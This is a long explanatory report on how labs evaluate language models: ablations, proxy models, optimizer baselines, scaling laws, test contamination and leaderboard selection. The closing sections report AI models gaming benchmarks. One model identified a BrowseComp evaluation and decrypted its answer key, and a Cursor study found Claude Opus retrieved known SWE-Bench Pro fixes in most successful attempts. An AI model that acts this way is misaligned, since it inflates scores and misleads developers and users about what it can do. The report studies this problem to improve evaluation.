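Most of the other removals also left the ceiling about the same and mainly affected how fast the model approached it. To make the speeds easier to compare, the researchers set every run's ceiling to the average and fitted the curves again, but this means any real difference in ceilings counts as a difference in speed.

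The curves predicted longer runs well. For example, one fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely matched its results up to 100,000. The ceiling is less certain, because it depends on the formula chosen for the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that two formulas fitted its training runs well, one a curve with a ceiling and the other a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling.

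### Ablating a prompt or a live system

A lab can also ablate a system without training anything. If Heron's customer service agent has a prompt with twelve instructions, its engineers can delete one, rerun the same tasks and compare the scores. Anthropic did this with one of its products after users complained of a decline. The eight-combination study of an agent's components cost $5 to $7 in total, so a team can afford to repeat this kind of test many more times than a training run.

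An ablation can also change the information a model is given. *LLMZero* (2026) describes an agent that chooses training settings for another model. When the researchers hid diagnostics such as how varied the trained model's answers were, and showed the agent only the reward, the average test score fell from 61.5% to 49.5%.

Instructions can also interact. Suppose two of Heron's instructions tell it to check a customer's identity. Deleting either one alone has no effect because the other still works, but an engineer who therefore deletes both will remove the check.

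### What an ablation proves

A well-run ablation establishes a component's causal effect on the chosen measure in a particular setup. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) cautions that this doesn't prove the component would help on another benchmark, or that the rest of the system is necessary. It also doesn't prove that a much larger model would benefit from the component.

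The effect can also reverse when the problems get harder. Cheng and colleagues tested two common additions to reinforcement learning, one that keeps a model's answers varied and one that keeps the model close to its starting point. Using both gave the best results on problems the original model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, but made training unstable on problems it solved in at most about 6% of attempts. A lab that had run only one of these experiments could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other kind of problem.

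An ablation also doesn't explain why a change works. Several groups have found benefits from document masking, and Hugging Face cites two explanations. One is that unrelated documents distract the model, and the other is that masking makes the model train on shorter stretches of text, which works better early in training. Masking changes both at once, so a lab that wants to know the reason has to vary text length separately.

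## Whether small experiments predict large models

Suppose a small test model does better when trained on one collection of text than on another, and Heron's builders want to know whether the full-size model would too. They can rarely check, because training full-size Heron on both collections would double the cost. If they train it only on the first and it turns out well, the second might still have produced a better model. To find out how often small experiments mislead, a lab has to train the larger model on every option, which is affordable only if the "large" model is itself fairly small.

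### Decision accuracy

Ai2 ran this experiment in *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which compared 25 data recipes, each a body of text together with the rules for filtering and mixing it. Some were well-known web collections, and others were variants, such as one without computer code or one limited to the 10% of documents that a quality filter scored highest. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each recipe with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. This took about 820,000 GPU-hours, roughly three times as many as SmolLM3's main training run.

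*Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs of choices that small models rank in the same order as large models. With 25 recipes there are 300 pairs, and random guessing would get about half of them right. To decide which recipe in each pair was really better, Magnusson and colleagues averaged the scores of each recipe's three 1B models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the 300 pairs correctly and got about 60 wrong. That is good accuracy given that a 150M run took only about 2% of the compute of a 1B run. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size.

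A lab can have high decision accuracy and still pick the wrong recipe. Suppose four recipes rank A, B, C, D in small models and B, A, C, D in large ones. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so decision accuracy is 83%, but the lab trains Heron on A when B is better. The 80% figure also includes pairs of very different recipes, which are easier to rank. A lab that has already thrown out the bad options will probably be less accurate on the remaining pairs, although a mistake between two nearly equal recipes does less harm.

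The ranking at full size is also uncertain. On most of the benchmarks, the standard deviation between 1B runs of the same recipe was as high as 2 points for some recipes. With three runs of each, the difference between two such recipes' average scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Some apparent errors in the small models' predictions may therefore be errors in the full-size ranking.

How well small models predict large ones also depends heavily on the benchmark. Small models could predict results on ARC-Easy, a set of fairly simple school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the 1B models used. Predicting results on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can tell how an everyday scene continues, took far more compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, decision accuracy rose above a trivial level only when the predictions came from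 unfinished checkpoints of the 1B models.

### Signal and noise

Retraining everything at full size to find out which benchmarks are useful would defeat the purpose. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, another study from Ai2, looked for a cheaper way to tell. They calculate two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoints / their average score

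The signal is how widely a benchmark spreads the scores of models that used similar amounts of compute, relative to their average score. The noise is how much a single model's score varies near the end of training, relative to its average. The model is changing very little by then, so most of that variation is chance. Dividing the signal by the noise gives the *signal-to-noise ratio*. If Heron's test models score between 40% and 50% with an average of 45%, the signal is 10/45, or 0.22. If the last checkpoints of a typical run also average 45% and have a standard deviation of half a point, the noise is 0.5/45, or 0.011, and the ratio is 20.

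A model's benchmark score can change a lot between checkpoints. One 1B model's ARC-Challenge score varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. If two recipes differ by a point, which one scores higher could depend on when the lab stopped training.

A lab can get a fair idea of which benchmarks are noisy by comparing scores from the last checkpoints of a single training run, without repeating the run. Heineman and colleagues tested this by training 20 more 1B models, ten with different starting values and ten with the data in a different order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

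Across benchmarks, the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and decision accuracy was 0.79, so the ratio accounts for about 63% of the variation in accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. HellaSwag, for example, has low noise because its scores change little from one checkpoint to the next, but it also has low signal because different recipes score close together. ARC-Challenge separates the recipes more, but its scores vary more between checkpoints.

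The 0.79 is probably a little too high, because the researchers considered 20 other ways of measuring spread and kept the one that correlated best with decision accuracy on the same data. But many of the others gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on that choice.

The ratio also suggests ways to improve a benchmark. One is to average the scores of several checkpoints instead of using only the last. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the small and the large models, the decision accuracy of 60M models on an average of 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Another is to drop noisy parts of the test. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, even though the test had far fewer questions. Extra questions, usually recommended for making a score more precise, help only if they separate the models being compared.

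Heineman and colleagues also suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions have errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because MMLU has 57 subjects and about seven would overlap by chance.

The largest improvement came from replacing right-or-wrong scores with bits per byte, the measure based on the probability a model assigns to a known correct answer. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the switch raised the signal-to-noise ratio for 1B models from 2.0 to 41.8. The switch also improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks when 150M models were used to predict the ranking of 1B models.

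On Minerva MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, decision accuracy rose from 51%, about what chance would give, to 90%. But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure at both model sizes, so changing the measure also changed the result being predicted. The 90% refers to which recipe makes correct answers more probable for the 1B model, and that might not be the recipe that lets the model solve more problems.

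Magnusson and colleagues found that the probabilities small models gave to correct programs in HumanEval and MBPP predicted which 1B models would write more working programs about 80% of the time. On two mathematics benchmarks, the same method did little better than chance. It exceeded 80% only when the researchers ranked the 1B models by probability too, instead of by problems solved. Models of that size solve so few mathematics problems that there may have been little real difference between them to predict. The result leaves open whether these probabilities are a useful guide for a lab whose final model will be good at mathematics.

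### How Ai2 chose its tests for Olmo 3

Ai2 applied these findings when it built OlmoBaseEval, the collection of 43 tasks that guided the development of Olmo 3. With so many tasks, almost any change will improve some scores and lower others, so the team needed averages it could interpret. Ettinger and colleagues collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models that other developers had released, then used software to repeatedly merge the tasks that ranked those models most similarly. They moved a few tasks by hand to give each group a consistent format, producing six groups, including mathematics, code and science questions.

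Averaging scores over a group of tasks reduces the risk of tuning the data to one benchmark. If a new batch of code improves the score on one programming test but not the group average, the team has less reason to think the code improved the model's programming in general. The grouping assumes that tasks measure the same ability if they rank models similarly, but tests of two unrelated abilities could also rank models similarly if larger models do better on both.

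Ai2 used different tests for small and large models. Its "easy" suite scores small experiments in bits per byte, and its main suite scores the final pretraining run and mid-training on tasks the models have to answer. The team checked that the easy suite could distinguish between small models and that large models had not saturated the main suite.

The team looked for noisy tasks using the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13B model and ten outside models that had used a similar amount of compute. It dropped BoolQ because models tended to swing between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. It kept CruxEval, which asks what a piece of code will output or what input it needs, because it tests a useful ability that the other tasks don't cover. But it left CruxEval out of the code average, where its noise would have hidden changes in the other tasks' scores. The team also stopped using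 samples of 1,000 questions and ran the full benchmarks where it could.

Ai2 then used the easy suite to help choose the pretraining data. It trained a "swarm" of *proxy models*, small models used to predict which choice will be better for a large one. Each had 30 million parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens from a different random mixture of the data sources. As a rule of thumb, Ai2 trained five models for every source or topic, so a choice among 24 web topics would take about 120. For each task, it fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the mixture. It then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

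This method is efficient because the search can cover mixtures that no model has trained on, but it relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest Olmo 3 model has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the proxies and trained on nearly 2,000 times as much text. The 80% decision accuracy in *DataDecide* was for predictions about models with only about seven times as many parameters. Ai2 developed the overall recipe on models of up to 7 billion parameters before applying it to the 32B model, which provides some protection against error. But the public results don't include a 32B model trained on a rejected mixture, so readers can't check whether the chosen mixture was better at that size.

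Ai2 also kept four benchmarks out of development and ran them only after release. Each one matches a broad ability that the team had been trying to improve. The results for mathematics and code show why this is useful:

| | Olmo 3 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, development tasks | 61.9 | 62.0 |
| DeepMind Math, held out | 29.6 | 40.3 |
| Code, development tasks | 39.7 | 36.3 |
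| LBPP, held out | 21.8 | 11.8 |

Olmo and Llama were level on the mathematics tasks that guided development, but Llama was well ahead on the held-out test, DeepMind Math. In code, Olmo's lead was larger on the held-out test than on the development tasks. Ai2 may have tuned its mathematics data too closely to the development tasks, or DeepMind Math may require a different kind of mathematics. With only one held-out benchmark for each ability, it is hard to tell which.

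*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on the previous generation, argued that every developer should keep some tasks unseen and say which ones. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a later model that Ai2 also did not run on the held-out tests until release. Holding out benchmarks gives a little less protection each time a lab reuses them, because its researchers have seen where the last model did badly.

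### When a small change in settings reverses the ranking

*DataDecide* used the same learning rate for all 25 recipes at each model size, set by a rule based on that size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that labs need a different comparison. They say that at frontier companies, a data team usually compares datasets under identical settings and recommends the winner, and a separate training team then tunes the settings for that dataset. The lab therefore needs the dataset that will be best after tuning, which may not be the one that does best under a shared setting.

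To test how much the choice of learning rate matters, researchers trained 125M-parameter models on DCLM, a widely used collection of web text, and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. They used two similar learning rates, both reasonable choices in practice. The original DCLM gave lower loss and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate. Model size was the same throughout, so a lab could have reached the wrong conclusion even before scaling up.

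Their explanation considers a single training step. The *gradient* of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the model a short distance the other way. The effect of one step on the test loss is approximately:

change in test loss ≈ −η (g_test · g_train) + (η² / 2) (g_trainᵀ H g_train)

Here η is the learning rate, and g_test and g_train are the gradients on the test text and the training text. The first term is large when the two gradients line up, which means learning from this dataset also helps with the test. In the second term, H describes the curvature of the test loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the model's parameters change. Where the curvature is high, a large step can overshoot and undo some of the improvement.

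Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature term of 20, while B has 0.8 and 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the test loss by 0.0090 and B by 0.0075, so A looks better. At 0.05, A lowers it by 0.0250 and B by 0.0275, so B looks better. The order changes at 0.04 because the effect of curvature grows with the square of the learning rate, while the effect of alignment grows only in proportion to it.

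Ideally, a lab would tune the settings separately for every dataset, but that would take many runs even on small models. Wang and colleagues propose training the proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, so that the curvature term hardly matters. The resulting models perform poorly, but the lab only needs to know how they rank against each other.

The researchers tested this on 23 recipes, tuning the larger models separately for each one, in a project that took more than 20,000 training runs. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. With a very small learning rate, the correlation between a 125M model and a 1B model from a different family rose above 0.95. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, those correlations mean that the small models order about 78% and 90% of pairs of recipes correctly. The lower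 figure is close to *DataDecide*'s 80%, though the recipes and tests were different.

The evidence for the remedy is limited to models of up to 1 billion parameters, as in *DataDecide*, and to training that uses each text once. Labs may repeat good data or change the mixture during training, and Wang and colleagues leave those cases for future work. Their proof that small learning rates preserve the ranking of datasets applies to random-feature models, which are much simpler than language models.

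The researchers say that at a very small learning rate, the ranking of recipes depends mainly on how similar the training text is to the test text. Their main test used text from a collection called the Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes were mixtures of parts of the Pile. That could make the recipes easier to rank than a lab's usual candidates. The method also improved the rankings on most of the downstream benchmarks, which is better evidence that it would help in practice.

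### Baselines that nobody tuned

The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. An *optimizer* is the rule that turns the gradient into changes to the model's parameters. Most labs have for years used one called AdamW. Papers have repeatedly claimed that a replacement trains models up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

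Wen and colleagues measured speed by the amount of data needed. If a new optimizer reaches a certain loss after 100 billion tokens and AdamW would need 130 billion, the speedup is 1.3. The comparison is fair only if AdamW runs with good settings, and in many earlier papers it did not. Several had copied their settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a 100M model. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than a properly tuned AdamW.

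Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. Weight decay, for example, controls how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero. Its best value was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for a similar optimizer called Lion, so a shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues instead tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change gave a significant improvement.

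With tuned baselines, no alternative optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. The best alternatives, such as Muon and Soap, were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the speedup no longer led to higher benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.2% across ten tasks and Muon 67.0%.

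The best optimizer also depended on how much data the models were trained on. Muon was best with a moderate amount of data for the model's size, but Soap and another optimizer overtook it with at least eight times as much. The ranking of two optimizers could also change several times during training, because labs lower the learning rate towards the end and some optimizers gain more from this than others. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing optimizers only after training has finished.

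Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage has to shrink. They derived how each optimizer's learning rate should change as a model gets wider and deeper, and added a rule for weight decay. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with incorrect rules the advantage quickly vanished as the models grew.

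Small tuning errors can have such a large effect because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that if loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, at the low end of published estimates, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in estimated compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide the whole benefit of a better optimizer.

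Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to predict the best settings for their 1.2B models instead of reusing their small-model settings. They checked the formula at that size with a full search, but only for AdamW, so a poorer prediction for Muon could explain part of the decline. Neither study goes beyond 1.4 billion parameters. Moonshot trained its much larger Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, which shows that the method works at that size, but there is no matching AdamW model to measure how much Muon helped.

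### How much tuning a small model needs

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, suggests that models of a few million parameters can be worth testing, even though they may seem too unreliable. It finds that small models obey regular patterns, but only if researchers tune them much more thoroughly than they usually do.

The researchers picked settings at random and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. A lab that tries four random settings thus has about a 28% chance of finding at least one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. If two 4-million-parameter models are only lightly tuned, the difference between their results may come mostly from luck in choosing settings.

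When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 settings per model size, they could not fit a reliable curve relating loss to model size. With 64, they could see the curve, and with 256, it accurately predicted the loss of a larger model. Trying this many settings takes relatively little compute when the models are small. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

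They tried the approach on an old question, whether a network should normalise its numbers before or after each layer's main calculation. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". The small experiments also favoured "before", which was easier to tune and had a lower loss at the sizes tested. When the researchers extended the two curves to much larger models, "before" stayed ahead if both designs were assumed to reach the same minimum loss eventually, but "after" eventually won if each curve could have its own minimum. The data from small models could not determine that minimum accurately, so the researchers advise against choosing a design by extrapolation alone.

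### Predicting task scores from scaling laws

Curves of this kind are called *scaling laws*. Testing at only one size can mislead, because a recipe that does worse than another in small models may do better in large ones. To account for this, a lab can train models of several sizes with each recipe, fit a curve to each recipe's results and compare the predictions for the full-size model.

Task scores are harder to predict than loss, because they often stay near chance level and then rise quickly. Labs therefore make the prediction in two steps. The first predicts the loss L from the compute C, and the second predicts accuracy from the loss:

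L = E + A / C^α

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

E is the lowest loss the model could reach, while A and α describe how quickly the loss approaches that limit. In the second formula, b is roughly the score from guessing, and a is how far the score can rise above it. The score rises fastest when the loss is near L₀, and k sets how steep the rise is.

Suppose E is 1.8, A is 1.2 and α is 0.1, with compute measured in units of the smallest run. On a test with b = 25%, a = 70 points, k = 8 and L₀ = 2.4, the formulas give:

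| Compute | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.56 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 2.28 | 76% |

The smallest model appears to have learned almost nothing about the task, although its loss contains useful information. But errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted accuracy. If the predicted loss for the largest model is 0.05 too high, its predicted accuracy falls from 76% to 70%.

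Heineman and colleagues used such curves to predict the scores of a 13B model from models of up to about a billion parameters. Their predictions were off by 1.4% of the true score on HellaSwag and by 39% on GSM8K. Switching to bits per byte reduced the error on 73% of the benchmarks but raised it from 8% to 28% on SQuAD, a reading test, so a lab has to check each task separately.

Prediction errors were also larger on benchmarks where the 13B model's score varied more between checkpoints. If that score varies by 2% near the end of training, a prediction within 1% of the last checkpoint's score was partly lucky.

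Even a small prediction error can lead a lab to choose the wrong recipe. If a lab predicts scores of 70% and 68% for two recipes and the true scores are 65% and 63%, both predictions are 5 points too high, but the lab still picks the better recipe. If it predicts 66% and 65% and the true scores are 65% and 66%, each prediction is off by only 1 point, but the lab picks the worse recipe. Magnusson and colleagues therefore tested eight scaling-law methods by their decision accuracy. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one small size. Recipes often seemed to overtake each other as models grew, so a better method could in principle beat this ranking.

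Many tasks don't follow a smooth curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend.

The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's models but followed a smooth curve in another's. The two groups had used some of the same training data, but one offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ scores showed a clear trend in the first group's models but not in the second's, probably because the first group's models covered a wider range of losses. All this evidence comes from two existing collections of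 models, so 39% is not a general success rate, but the evidence does show that a lab can't assume its own tasks will scale smoothly.

The text a lab uses to measure loss can also change which dataset looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared how models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, scored on CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code.

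The hopeful results for very small models don't extend to choosing training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues limit their method to experiments that keep the data fixed, because a lower loss is no longer a reliable sign of a more capable model once the data changes.

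## How scores rise without a better model

Chance raises a benchmark score about as often as it lowers one, and a lab can estimate the size of the effect. Other errors nearly always raise the score. Test questions get into the training data, labs publish the luckiest of many results, developers tune against the same test for months, and agents look up the answers. The model really achieved the score the lab reports, but it is no better for customers.

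### Test questions in the training data

Language models train on much of the public web, where many benchmarks are published. *Contamination* means that test items or their answers are in a model's training data, or that the model can access them during the test.

The most direct way to check whether test questions appeared in the training data is an *overlap search*. Software takes every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in a test question and looks for it in the training data. A 50-word question has 38 such runs, and several matches suggest that the model has seen the question. The lab can delete the matching documents before training, or report a separate score for the questions without a match. But changing one word in every ten breaks all 38 runs, so the search misses paraphrases. It also misses translations, and it raises false alarms when, for example, a reading test quotes a famous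 speech. Only someone with the training data can run the search, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed model.

Some benchmark designers put a *canary string*, a long random code, in every file. Ordinary text never contains the code, so developers can find and discard any document that does. If a finished model can reproduce the code, the benchmark's files were probably in its training data. However, people who paste a question into a forum rarely copy the code, and the code keeps files out of training data only if developers filter for it. An agent with web access can also use the code to search for the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* tells its model grader to fail an agent that gets a solution this way.

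Outsiders can instead write a new test that closely matches the original and compare models' scores on the two. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. The researchers commissioned GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 new problems of similar style and difficulty, which no existing model could have trained on. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and in several model families the drop appeared at almost every size. Many of the leading models' scores hardly dropped.

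With 1,000 questions in each test and scores near 80%, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 points but not one of 8. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the original GSM8K text. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, and this relationship accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranking of the drops. Training on problems that closely resemble GSM8K could explain some of the rest, and an overlap search would not detect such training.

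*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cheaper way to make a matching test, which is to change the numbers in GSM8K questions. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, made more logical errors on the changed questions, with a gap of 6%, while GPT-4o's gap was about 1%. Two other models did 2% better on the changed questions. Contamination can't explain an improvement, so a drop of 1% or 2% is weak evidence of contamination.

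Labs use similar methods to adjust their own scores. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a model estimate the probability that each SWE-bench solution came from memory, counting word-for-word copying as evidence but not similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks, using stricter and looser cut-offs, and recalculated the scores. According to *Section 6*, a set of notes on the model's system card, the scores were stable and Mythos Preview stayed ahead at every cut-off. This is good evidence against copying, but a model that remembers the idea behind a fix and writes its own code could still pass the filter.

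Anthropic also rewrote questions from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the new versions, and the other models also improved slightly. Memorizing the original questions therefore probably did little to raise scores, although the new questions may have been a bit easier, which could hide a small effect. Anthropic also found many images from MMMU-Pro, another visual test, in its training data. It could not easily make replacements of equal difficulty, so it left the benchmark out of the system card.

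Cleaning the training data doesn't help if the model can find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. A summary of the findings, *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, reports that the model came across a leaked answer in 9 of the 1,266 problems. In two others, it worked out that it was taking a benchmark, identified which one, and decrypted the answer key.

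Several agents working together reached answers in these unintended ways on 0.87% of problems, compared with 0.24% for a single agent, because they used more tokens and so were more likely to come across leaked material. The effect on the score was less than a point in both cases, but it can be much larger on coding benchmarks.

### Picking the luckiest candidate

Even on a clean test, the best of several finished models usually scores too high, just as the best of several training recipes does. If Heron's builders score 20 equally good candidates with a standard error of 1.5 points, the winner's score will on average be about 2.8 points above its true ability. The bias grows with the number of candidates, though more and more slowly:

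| Equally good candidates | Average luck in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

These figures are for candidates whose luck is independent. If the candidates take the same test and tend to fail the same tasks, they share some of their luck, and the bias is smaller.

Real candidates differ in ability, so choosing the one with the best score is still worthwhile. If the candidates' true abilities also have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner of 20 will score about 4 points above the average candidate but will really be only about 2 points better. A lab that publishes the winning score will therefore exaggerate the improvement. To get an unbiased score, it has to test the winner on new tasks, not just rerun the old ones.

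### Llama 4 and the arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, examined this kind of selection in public rankings. The arena let companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels and published scores only for the models that were later made public. Between January and March 2025, the study counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. The study found no private models from academic labs.

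To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model that had looked about equally good in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the company that runs the arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the difference between the identical copies was noise, because their margins of error overlapped. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as the arena had room for. By its estimate, choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 Elo points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

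The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how much luck can raise a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates from its simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. LMArena is right that these numbers depend on how much variation between models the simulation assumes. But the margins of error for the identical copies were around 20 points, so each score had a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points by luck, enough to make it appear to win 53% of votes against an equally good model. With 3,000 votes per model, the standard error would be about 6 points and the best of 50 would gain about 14, which is close to LMArena's estimate.

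A variant can be better at pleasing arena voters without being better at much else, though LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a real improvement and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with the arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, while the version that developers could download ranked about 32nd when the arena tested it.

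Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the arena, and LMArena's business depends on trust in its rankings. The researchers recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting each company to about three private variants at a time.

The arena has adopted neither, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Companies can still test several variants privately, but the winner's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A company that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. These rules address luck and substituted models, but they don't stop a company from using the private results to tailor a model to the voters.

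### Using the same test again and again

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. This observation, known as *Goodhart's law*, is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A test can wear out in this way even if nobody trains on its questions. Suppose a test has 500 yes/no questions and its owner reveals only the total score of each submission. A cheat submits 100 sets of random answers, and about half score above 50%. The cheat reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sets. These combined answers will score about 64% on this test and about 50% on any other. With 400 sets, the score on this test rises to about 76%.

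*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) showed how to limit this damage, which comes from *adaptive* use, where each result influences what researchers try next. Researchers submit models to software that controls access to the held-out set. The software compares each model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Researchers can then query the held-out set a very large number of times, provided that only a limited number of queries expose overfitting.

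In one simulation, the labels were random, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Ordinary reuse of the held-out set made a classifier look more than 60% accurate, while a held-out set protected against this effect correctly showed no improvement.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) looked for the same problem in real research by rebuilding the test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, but the classifiers stayed in almost the same order, and an improvement on the old test usually came with a slightly larger improvement on the new one. If researchers had been overfitting the old test, the newer classifiers' lead should have shrunk.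 Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new photographs were a little harder.

ImageNet's size may have protected it. With 50,000 test images and a score near 75%, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so even the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good classifiers would gain only about 0.6 points by luck. On a benchmark with 66 tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good models could gain as much as 11 points by luck if their scores varied independently.

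The ImageNet result is a reasonable guide for language models when a lab uses a large test only to compare finished models, but a poor one when the test also shapes training. ImageNet classifiers mostly learned from the same fixed set of photographs, whereas language model developers choose their own training data and can add more of whatever raises their benchmark scores. The resulting gains differ between developers, so they can change the rankings. GSM1k showed large drops in some model families and hardly any in others. Oat-Zero gained 7 points on the 2024 AIME problems and almost nothing on the 2025 ones. Reinforcement learning is closer to the worst case that Dwork and colleagues studied, because it uses the grader's judgments to change the model at every step.

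An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows how specific such gains can be. When the researchers raised the share of arena conversations in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, which uses arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and is graded by a model, so the result doesn't show that the model would do better with human voters. The objection is fair, but a lab that judged progress by ArenaHard would still have thought its model was much better in general.

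### Agents that copy the answer

The original fixes for SWE-bench and for SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are online, and OpenAI found that some models can reproduce them from training. An agent can also look them up during the test, on the web or in a copy of the project's history left in the test environment.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works on the AI coding tool Cursor, measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved known fixes when attempting SWE-Bench Pro. An auditing model read 731 transcripts without access to the pass or fail results. Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted web access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

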